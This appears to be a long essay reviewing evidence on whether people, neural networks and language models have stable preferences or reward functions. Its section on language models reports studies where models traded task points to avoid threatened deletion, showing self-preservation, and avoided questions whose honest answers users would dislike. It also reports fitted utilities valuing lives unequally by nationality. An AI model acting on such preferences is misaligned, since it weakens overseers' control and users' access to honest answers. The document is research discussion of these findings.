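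(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

The machine's program contains only an arithmetical rule, which replaces m with 15/(6m + 20) − ½. When m is 0, the rule also gives 0.25. A machine that moved to 0.3 would have failed the check.

For the second check, Biehl and Virgo list a reward of 4 for action 1 in condition 1 and −4 in condition 2, and rewards of 0 and −3 for action 2. The machine takes action 1 when m is below about 0.12 and action 2 otherwise. So when it is certain of condition 1, it takes action 2 and gets 0 instead of 4. The numbers appear to be costs from Sondik's problem that should have had their signs reversed, and the machine's choices make sense once we reverse them. The slip illustrates Armstrong's point about reversed reward functions, since we can tell which signs are right only by assuming that the machine is good at getting what it wants.

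The test requires exact use of Bayes' rule, so it excludes any system that only approximates the rule, probably including every animal. A machine can pass with false beliefs, even beliefs about a world that doesn't exist, as long as it reasons from them perfectly.

It also allows reward tables like the pen's again. For any machine whose next state depends only on its present state and its input, we can say that the hidden feature is a copy of the machine's own internal state, that the machine always knows the copy's state, and that its reward function is a table of ones and zeros like the pen's. Under this interpretation, the machine's beliefs are always correct and its actions are always the best available. Saying only that some interpretation passes therefore tells us nothing about the machine. Biehl and Virgo can accept this, because they define an agent as a system together with a particular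 interpretation, and a particular interpretation can fail. For example, if an engineer claims that a robot vacuum cleaner's memory represents where the dirt is, we can check whether the memory changes as it should when the dust sensor goes off.

### What full access to the internals can settle

Armstrong's theorem concerns a person's policy. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, he said that we might learn more from the wiring of the brain, but only with extra assumptions.

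His chess program that holds on to its bishops shows why. Suppose we read its code and find that it scores positions by adding up the pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a knight and 6 for a bishop, which most players value at about 3. We would then know how the program works, but we would still have to decide whether it wants to keep its bishops or wants to win and overestimates how much they help. A note in the code that called the total "estimated chance of winning" would suggest the second answer, but deleting the note wouldn't change how the program plays.

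We can reply that a number's label doesn't matter, only how the program uses it. Suppose the program finds a checkmate that requires giving up both bishops. If it takes the checkmate, the bishops were a means to winning, and the 6 is a bad estimate. If it passes up the win to save them, it values them for their own sake. This is the same test that separated the mouse's ends from its means, and either result is possible, so this reply isn't trivial. As with the snack robot, we have to assume that the program is trying to increase its score, but we can make that assumption once, for every program of this kind, without knowing anything about chess.

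Another difficulty is that different parts of a system can seem to be its goal. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that a thermostat, unlike most chess programs, has a setting that represents its target and that we can change. The thermostat has a goal if a goal is a stored target that guides behaviour, but not if having a goal requires predicting consequences.

We have to assume more to identify a person's values. A dieter looking at sweets may have both a craving and a resolution in his brain, and both may affect what he does. We could use a complete wiring diagram of his brain to work out how strong each one is and which will win, but not which to call his values and which to call interference, even if researchers can find signals in the brain that track how much he values each option. So Armstrong's argument is much stronger for people than for chess programs, because a person may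 not have any single score that everything else in the brain serves.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can read goals from the inside of a system at all. Two systems might pursue cheese using different internal mechanisms, so what we learn from one may not help us with the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for cheese may represent it only as something yellow.

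Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks of sorting points into groups, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly. But a network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two kinds of network sort points differently, the information must be in the weights in some form. The experiment shows that one method couldn't extract it. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points has a goal.

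Researchers have had more success with the activity inside a single network while it runs. The studies of a language model in a maze, for example, recovered an approximate map and rough values for different positions. But a probe may find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, we have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had programmed it to plan. They trained simple probes to predict from the network's internal activity where it would later move and which way it would push the boxes. They could make the network follow a different route by altering its activity to represent that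 route.

This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, which neither Alexander's robot nor a list of moves does. But it doesn't show what the plans are for. The network might be aiming to get the boxes onto the marked squares, or onto squares of the colour that the marked squares had in every puzzle it had seen. To find out, we would have to repaint the squares and watch where it planned to push the boxes.

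## Evidence on whether people have stable preferences

If someone has a settled preference between two gambles, it shouldn't matter whether we ask them to choose one or to put a price on each. In practice it matters a great deal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- The *safe bet* has a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
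- The *risky bet* has a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first of three experiments, 173 male students chose between a safe bet and a risky one in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but when they did, they usually asked a higher price for the risky one. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. 127 of the students reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet.

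The students weren't indifferent between the bets. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), those who chose a safe bet rated their preference at 3.1 on average, whether or not their prices later agreed with it. We can work out how often reversals occurred in each experiment from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report:

| Experiment | People | Price they named | Chose the safe bet, priced the risky one higher | Chose the risky bet, priced the safe one higher |
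|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Lowest selling price, real | 56% | 11% |

In the third experiment the students played the bets for money. They made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before they gave the third.

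Random mistakes alone can't explain the results. Suppose each student has one true preference but sometimes misreports it when choosing or pricing. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.295 to fit the first experiment, but it can't be more than 0.25.

One student in the third experiment chose the safe bet all three times. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript, his final prices were 550 points for the risky bet and 400 for the safe one. If he acted on all his answers, a trader could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The trader would then own both bets again, and the student would have lost 150 points.

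The researchers interviewed 11 students and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how such a series of trades would work, and two refused. So most of these students did feel pressure to be coherent, but only when someone pointed out the problem.

### Two procedures with different answers

Economists were at first suspicious of the experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) found that preference reversals remained common under better incentives and stricter controls, though they had expected reversals to disappear or at least become much rarer. In their first experiment, students who had chosen the safe bet priced the risky one higher 56 per cent of the time when nothing was at stake, and 70 per cent of the time when they were playing for money.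 Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation is that people use different procedures for the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A choice has no such starting point, so the chance of winning and the size of the possible loss matter more. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. People chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the risky bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34 per cent of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. The relative size of the prizes affected their prices but not their choices. Later eye-tracking research found that people look more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts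 when pricing.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, measured how much people valued a bet both by asking them directly and by inferring the value from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. If someone usually takes the bet over $3 but usually takes $5 over the bet, its inferred value is between $3 and $5. Preference reversals largely disappeared with inferred values, but the same people reversed as strongly as ever with stated values.

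So people's choices mostly agreed with one another, and their stated prices also followed a regular pattern, but the choices and the prices disagreed. A machine that had to pick a bet for one of these people would pick differently depending on whether it used their choices or their prices. Both methods influence the answers people give. Choices are what people usually have to make, which is a reason to rely on them, but *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports 22 studies in which features of the context, such as how the researchers framed the options, affected choices more than prices. The proposed reason is that people who name a price can draw on what similar goods cost in shops.

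Preference reversals also occur in ethical judgments. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked 500 people across three studies to compare the ethics of two treatments, one more effective and the other giving patients a better quality of life. In some tasks, people chose between the treatments or rated them. Others were matching tasks, in which people typically fill in a missing figure to make two options equally good. People gave more weight to effectiveness when matching than when choosing or rating. Ethical judgments are closer to what we usually mean by values than prices for gambles are, and they also depended on how the researchers asked.

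### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that people may have no particular price in mind for a familiar product until someone suggests one. They asked 55 business students to turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, so that 34 became $34, and to say whether they would pay it for each of six products. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

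Ariely and colleagues called this *coherent arbitrariness*. Armstrong and Mindermann treated the same result as a bias that an adequate planner would have to reproduce. Calling it a bias assumes that each student had a true price and that the digits moved them away from it. On the more radical reading, the students had no true price, and their only definite preference was for the keyboard over the trackball.

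A second experiment used an unpleasant sound, which has no market price. Students heard it through headphones and said whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents in one group, or 50 cents in the other. They then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing it for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the sound would last longer.

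Later researchers have often found weaker effects. The original $40 difference for the keyboard is imprecise, because each fifth of the 55 students contained only about 11 people. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried to repeat the experiment and, as quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, found that an arbitrary number had a very weak effect on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that such effects are robust when people estimate facts, but that results for preferences have been inconsistent. In one large experiment, people first said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a price they could see was random, and that price had no effect on what they later asked for it. Across 53 studies of buying and selling prices, the average effect is moderate, and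 smaller than the first experiments suggested.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the claim, that an irrelevant number can change the price someone names, at least in some conditions, but usually by less than a factor of three. The ranking of the two computer accessories also stayed the same, so a host who wanted to give a student one of them would know which to choose, even if nobody could say what the keyboard was worth to the student in dollars.

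### Defending a choice one did not make

People also seem to have less access to their own preferences than they think. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13 per cent of these trials, and including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to about a quarter. Some explained their choice by mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

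People may have had a slight preference when they first chose and then forgotten it, and little depended on the answer, so this doesn't show that they had no preference. But it weakens the suggestion, made in reply to Armstrong's theorem, that we can learn what people want from what they say about themselves, because a participant who praises the earrings is sincere but is giving a reason that can't have produced the choice.

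Johansson and colleagues later found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to pick that face when they saw the same pair again. If this is general, choosing can create a preference as well as reveal one. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic used lotteries with real payments to test a related claim, that merely having chosen something makes people like it more, and found no such effect. People may be easier to influence about faces, which they have little information to judge by, than about lotteries whose prizes and odds they can see.

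### Consistency within a session and over years

In some large experiments, however, people's choices are fairly consistent. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used the methods that economists apply to shopping. More than a thousand Dutch adults each made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. The computer would pay out only one account, and each was equally likely to be chosen. It drew a new budget line at random for every decision, so a blue token might cost twice as much as a red one in one round and half as much in the next.

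The average score on Afriat's efficiency index was about 0.88, where 1 means that some utility function fits every choice. Twenty-five budget lines that often cross are a much harder test than two days of buying fruit, and people who choose at random usually score a good deal lower. Scores varied widely, and a household that scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, even after Choi and colleagues controlled for several other possible explanations.

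A high score shows that a person's choices fit some utility function, but not which kind. Other researchers reanalysed these data and two similar datasets and found that expected utility theory described some high scorers much better than others. People's scores can also depend on the setting, as the earlier comparison between an experiment and shopping records showed.

People can get high scores and still show reversals because they make all 25 choices in one session and answer the same kind of question each time. Suppose our shopper with $10 decides on Monday to spend 80 per cent of her money on apples whatever they cost. If apples cost $2 and pears $1, she buys four apples and two pears. If the prices are swapped, she buys eight apples and one pear. She could make 25 such choices and get a perfect score. On Tuesday she arrives in a different mood, or someone has just praised pears, so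 she spends 80 per cent on pears throughout and gets another perfect score.

But the two sessions together include the baskets that conflicted earlier, (4, 2) and (2, 4), so her combined record fails GARP. Coherent arbitrariness is similar, in that something unimportant sets the starting point and later answers stay consistent with it. Testing someone in a single session can show whether they follow a rule, but not whether they will follow the same rule next week.

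To find out whether preferences are stable, researchers have to test the same people more than once. The largest review so far, by Bagaïni and colleagues (2025), combined 358 measures of attitudes to risk, with data from more than half a million people. People's reports of how willing they are to take risks, and how often they do, were more stable over time than their choices in experimental tasks. But the measures agreed poorly with one another, so they may not all reflect a single attitude to risk.

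Measurements of a preference can vary even when the preference is stable. In a 1951 experiment that Loomes and Pogrebna describe, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize, which varied in size. Each person saw each version up to 14 times over several weeks. One man never accepted when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between those amounts he accepted sometimes, and more often as the prize rose.

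We can describe this man as having a stable preference that produces variable choices. If researchers tested many people like him only once a year, the results would look unstable. If people's attitudes to risk never changed but half of the variance in their test scores was noise, the correlation between one year's scores and the next would be only 0.5. Asking each person more questions would raise the correlation by averaging out the noise. It would not remove differences caused by real changes in preference, or the difference between choosing and pricing, which is systematic.

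### Dopamine as evidence of a reward function

If people give different answers depending on how we ask the question, we might hope to look in their brains for what they want instead. The strongest candidate for a reward function there comes from research on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a monkey unexpectedly received a drop of juice, the neurons fired rapidly. After a light had reliably come before the juice, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the light came on but no juice followed, they fired less than usual when the juice was due.

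Computer scientists had already invented a learning rule that fits this pattern, called temporal-difference learning. It relies on a *reward prediction error*, which is the difference between how well things are going and how well the learner expected them to go:

δ = r + β V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V is the total reward it expects from a situation onwards, and β is the discount factor. Suppose the juice gives a reward of 1 and β is also 1. Before any learning, V is 0 everywhere, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, V is 1 while the light is on. The error is now 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when the light appears, 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the expected juice arrives, and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if the juice doesn't arrive.

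Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes some dopamine responses as closely parallel to these errors. DeepMind (2020) refined the account using recordings from mice. Different dopamine neurons seemed to encode different predictions, so the same reward exceeded one neuron's prediction and fell short of another's. Together, the neurons could represent the whole range of possible rewards, not only the average.

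This matters for the argument about reward functions because r appears in the formula. If the brain computes such errors, something in it must score what happens. That score would be a real quantity that shapes behaviour, like the numbers stored in the snack robot, and not just one of the many reward functions that fit a policy. We could also tell whether a high score counts as good or bad, by the same convention as for the robot, since animals repeat actions that are followed by positive errors.

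But dopamine activity is not the reward, because a treat that someone fully expects produces no error, although it may be worth as much as ever. To work out r from the activity of these neurons, we would also have to know what the person expected. The signal doesn't measure pleasure either. Kent Berridge and others have shown that rats with almost no dopamine still react to sugar as if they like it, but make no effort to get it.

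In *AI alignment and human reward*, Butlin (2021) asks whether AI should learn to promote the human reward function, supposing we have one. He points out that people have various kinds of desires and preferences, and also reward functions if our brains use reinforcement learning. Anyone planning to build AI that learns what people value therefore has to specify which of these ways of valuing things they mean. Butlin finds some reason to think that powerful AI aligned with our reward functions would help us lead good lives, but considers this very uncertain because of unresolved questions about human psychology.

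An advantage of reward functions over preferences is that they may depend less on mistaken beliefs. For example, a woman may want to become a lawyer because she thinks she would enjoy the work. If she is wrong, she prefers a legal career even though her reward function does not favor it, and a machine that could distinguish the two could warn her.

But the man who comes home with sweets shows the opposite problem. His reward function may score sugar highly because sugar was scarce for his ancestors, and on reflection he may wish it did not. A reward function of this kind can only score what reaches the brain. Someone who wants her grandchildren to be happy after she dies cares about something that will never produce a signal in her brain. A machine that promoted only her reward function would have no reason to help them after her death, and while she lived it could satisfy that function equally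 well by making her believe they were happy.

### Neurons that track value

A person choosing between apples and a concert ticket has to compare things that have little in common. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by giving each option a value on a single scale, called a *common currency*. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published influential evidence for this view. They recorded from neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

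Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons whose firing followed the value of whatever the monkey chose, so such a neuron would respond about equally to those two amounts. Other neurons followed the value of one of the juices on offer, or which juice the monkey chose. In 2008 they reported that the responses to a juice stayed much the same when they changed the other juice on offer. In people, brain scans show that overlapping regions respond to money, food and attractive faces. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* criticizes the idea that the brain values different goods in a common currency, but acknowledges evidence that one of these regions tracks the rate at which people trade money for the chance to look at attractive faces.

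Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that such findings don't show that the brain computes values and uses them to choose. They accept that it sometimes can, but doubt that it normally does. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Such a neuron's response reflects the result of a comparison, so the brain can't use it to make that comparison.

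Another possibility is that the neurons distinguish between options without ranking them. If a neuron fires at a different rate for each of three juices, in no particular order, its firing has a one-in-three chance of rising or falling steadily with their value. Some neurons in the region fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relationship with value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons represent amounts on a common scale, two new offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce about the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no one who had run this test.

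Their deepest objection is that researchers have no measure of value apart from behaviour. Suppose we find neurons whose activity matches a monkey's choices perfectly. They might represent value, or whatever the monkey is inclined to choose for any reason, including habit and attention. To tell these apart, we would need cases where the monkey's choices depart from its values, and we can't identify them without already knowing its values. An observer with full access to the brain would therefore face much the same difficulty as Armstrong's observer who knows a person's whole policy.

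Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex give mixed results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose between foods as before when researchers switched off part of the region. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced, and suggest that it represents the structure of a task more generally. But when Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues (2020) stimulated the region electrically in monkeys, a weak current made the monkeys choose as if one of the offers had become more valuable, and a strong current made their choices more erratic. Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, still takes the traditional view that the region represents the reward value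 of tastes, touches and faces.

### Choosing without comparing values

If the brain doesn't compare values, it may choose by a rule of thumb instead. Someone using the *priority heuristic* considers the most important respect in which the options differ, and picks the better one if the difference is big enough. Otherwise they move on to the next respect. This rule reproduces many of the irregularities in how people choose between gambles, including some cycles, without adding up what an option is worth.

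Another possibility is that we learn directly what to do. In Hayden and Niv's example, an animal can take four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It repeats whatever turns out better than expected, and may end up always taking the third action. Its tendencies to take the four actions are then 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as it can this way, but we can't tell from these numbers that it prefers two drops to one, or that the fourth action is as good as the third.

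An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. They then had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. If the first wins a dollar a quarter of the time and the second loses a dollar a quarter of the time, the first is better. But people tended to pick the second. They seemed to have learned to choose it when the alternative was worse, and to have kept choosing it when the alternative was better.

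Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that value still plays a role in these examples, but at a different stage. The animal with four actions doesn't consult values when it acts, but it needed a reward signal on a single scale to learn what to do. Likewise, people who use rules of thumb have to pick a rule. Sripada cites experiments in which people seemed to learn from experience which rule gave good results for the least effort. A model based on expected value predicted their behaviour better than simpler models did. He concedes that someone following such a rule doesn't choose between the options directly by their value.

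He also argues that a common currency can explain inconsistent choices. Suppose employers are evenly divided between a candidate with a good personality and one with a strong work ethic, and then a third candidate applies who closely resembles the first. In experiments of this kind, the third candidate draws support mainly from the first, so those two might end up with 25 per cent each and the second with 50. According to one well-tested model, each employer's attention moves back and forth between personality and work ethic, and each candidate's value builds up during this process. The two similar candidates share the advantage when the employer is considering personality, but the other candidate has the advantage alone when the employer is considering work ethic.

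This is a good reply to the claim that inconsistent choices rule out values in the brain. But on this account, the brain assembles those values during each decision from whatever the person notices. Sripada agrees that no standard utility function can represent choices like the employers'. His reply about learning has a similar limit. A reward signal may have trained the animal with four actions, but that doesn't give it a stored ranking of all four. So even if the brain has a common currency, a machine that read it perfectly during one decision might still mispredict the next, when the person was choosing from a different list.

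## Evidence on whether language models have preferences

A person may price bets inconsistently and still clearly prefer tea to coffee, but researchers disagree about whether language models have any preferences at all. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, and then usually to give answers that people rate highly. A model that chooses curing a disease over owning a parrot may therefore only be repeating what people tend to say.

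Saying that a model has preferences is informative if researchers fix the options in advance and the stated preferences predict the model's choices better than a simpler description would. The evidence is stronger if the preferences stay the same when the situation changes, or if something inside the model represents them and guides what it does.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a fixed list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

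They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because models don't always answer the same way, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model should choose x over y with probability

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the cure has an average utility of 2, the parrot has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the cure with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

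Mazeika and colleagues called a model's preferences coherent if the model clearly favoured one option in most pairs and its choices rarely formed cycles. They also tested how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge did better on all three measures. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

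This meets the requirement of fixed objects, and the utilities predict choices far better than chance. There is some evidence that they also predict answers to open questions. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Simple probes could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity, although that alone doesn't show that the model uses them to choose.

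A model that only repeated common opinions might pass most of these tests. Its answers would also become more consistent as it became more capable, because it would predict what people say more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggested that this is because their training text overlaps.

However, some of the utilities are hard to explain as common opinion. The researchers fitted the utility of N lives in each country with the curve a ln N + b, then used the curves to work out how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that GPT-4o might deny any such preference if asked directly.

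### Making an option better or worse

If a model cares about something, its choices should change sensibly when it stands to get more or less of it. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested this with a game. A model picked 1, 2 or 3, got that many points, and was told to get as many as it could. But picking 3 brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, there was no penalty, but picking 2 earned the model free time.

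The researchers tested eight models on six versions of the game, and ran each version 50 times at every level of severity. Severity had a statistically significant effect on the choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and version. The researchers counted a combination as meaningfully coherent only if the choices showed a sizeable change that was either smooth or a single sharp switch, and only five met this standard. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

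The five that passed meet the requirement of fixed objects. They also respond to a change in what an action will do, although the researchers only described the consequences. Three of the five involved deletion. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 when there was no threat of deletion and stopped picking it when there was any.

The other 43 combinations are weaker evidence against preferences than they may seem. Opus 4.1 didn't change its choices when the threat was shutdown, which counts as having no trade-off. But it may have given priority to the points because the instructions told it to. In at least five of the combinations that the researchers classed as weak, the model went from always choosing an option to never choosing it, but the change wasn't steady enough to pass their test.

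Mikaelson and colleagues also checked whether models avoided penalties only to earn more points later. They repeated the game, telling the models it was the final round, and the resulting changes didn't fit that explanation.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For example, if the outcome is that a country relaxes its censorship, a weaker version might relax it only for novels, and a stronger one might abolish it. They made 100 sets of seven versions, ordered by strength, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers relaxed censorship to some other outcome should also prefer no censorship to that outcome.

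The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model separately with reasoning switched on and off. For each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement, they checked whether the model chose the ladder's statement at least as often at every step up. This held for 59.5 per cent of pairings on average, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent across configurations. Yet when choosing between two steps of the same ladder, models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. So a model could prefer A to B, and an improved A to the original, and still choose B over the improved A.

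Coherence didn't increase with model size either. Of the three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one, Mini, was the most coherent. Turning on reasoning made all three more coherent, and the smallest, Nano, was more coherent with reasoning than the largest was without it.

| Configuration | Curves that never dip | Curves with a clear upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
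| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |

The last column shows a problem with using dips to measure coherence. A flat curve never dips, so a program that always answered "A" would get a perfect score, because each statement would win half the trials at every step. Opus 4.6 has the best score in the table and also the fewest curves with a clear upward trend. The lack of a trend may be sensible, because if the other statement is about saving many lives, every version of the censorship statement should lose to it. But a high score doesn't necessarily show that a model responds to improvements. A low score can also exaggerate a model's incoherence, since one different answer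 out of 20 is enough to cause a dip.

Ajayi and colleagues' other test is more informative. They used each statement's position on its ladder to predict choices they had held back, then repeated the test with the positions shuffled. The real positions scored 91.8 per cent and the shuffled ones 66.4 per cent, where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect. So the models' choices follow the quality of the options more closely than they follow a shuffled order, even though they often depart from the exact order.

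### Why another study found that coherence grows

A few months later, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reported that coherence does increase with capability. They argued that most earlier experiments had tested only what models say they prefer, so they had each of 20 models begin the tasks it chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions from a set of 200, said which it would rather answer, and then answered it. In another, it chose between two professional tasks.

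More capable models made fewer cyclical choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation comes from models that tend to pick whichever option is in a particular position. Without the six models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. For professional work it weakened to −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Position bias may help explain the disagreement with Ajayi and colleagues. The program that always answers "A" gets a perfect score for having no dips, but a quarter of its triples would form cycles in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because they put the options in random order. So if weaker models have more position bias, coherence will appear to grow with capability on Wang and colleagues' measure, while the bias may have little effect on the score for dips.

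The choice of models also matters. Wang and colleagues compared models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, whereas the clearest comparison in *Incoherent Values?* is between three sizes of one model. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which could make the small ones unusually consistent.

Reasoning may also account for some of the correlation between capability and coherence. The six weakest models in Wang and colleagues' list never reason before answering, while the six strongest all can. Ajayi and colleagues found that a given model is more coherent when it reasons.

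*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests that calculation might make models' choices more coherent. Newer models make more stable choices between gambles and are also more risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble close to its average payout. Models were most risk-neutral when they could reason or see both options together, as they would need to do to calculate the averages. A calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so it would make a model's choices coherent whether or not the model cared about the payout. Developers also train some models directly to ignore irrelevant details in a prompt, according to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026).

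Wang and colleagues' results on particular tasks are in some ways better evidence of preferences than the cycles are. Models given a choice between a task and the same task at double the length chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This held when the amount of text required was the same, so a tendency to pick shorter answers doesn't explain it. The difference was larger in more capable models.

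The models also strongly preferred questions that invited the kind of writing they produce when they can write about anything, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. These preferences concern fixed options and go beyond the obvious mechanical rule. But the models announced each choice before starting work, and it isn't clear that having to do a task matters to a model the way spending money matters to a shopper.

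### Whether preferences affect anything else

A preference would be of limited interest if it affected only answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences also affect their work on other tasks. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

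Three other language models judged the results without seeing the incentive. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have written better, since in a separate comparison where both prompts offered the same outcome, work written with a direct appeal to do well beat work written without one 76.8 per cent of the time. Offering a harmful outcome made the work worse, so models don't ignore these consequences altogether.

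The fitted utilities therefore meet the requirement of predicting choices, but they don't predict effort. A rat that has learned to dislike a food presses the lever less, whereas these models worked equally hard for outcomes at opposite ends of their rankings. One explanation is that the utilities don't motivate the models. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, or have learned in training to do equally good work whoever benefits. Most of the outcomes involved saving people of different religions and countries, or animals of different species, and a model that wrote worse essays for some of them would be showing a prejudice that developers try to remove.

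*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in games. The researchers used models' answers to predict the models' choices in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself.

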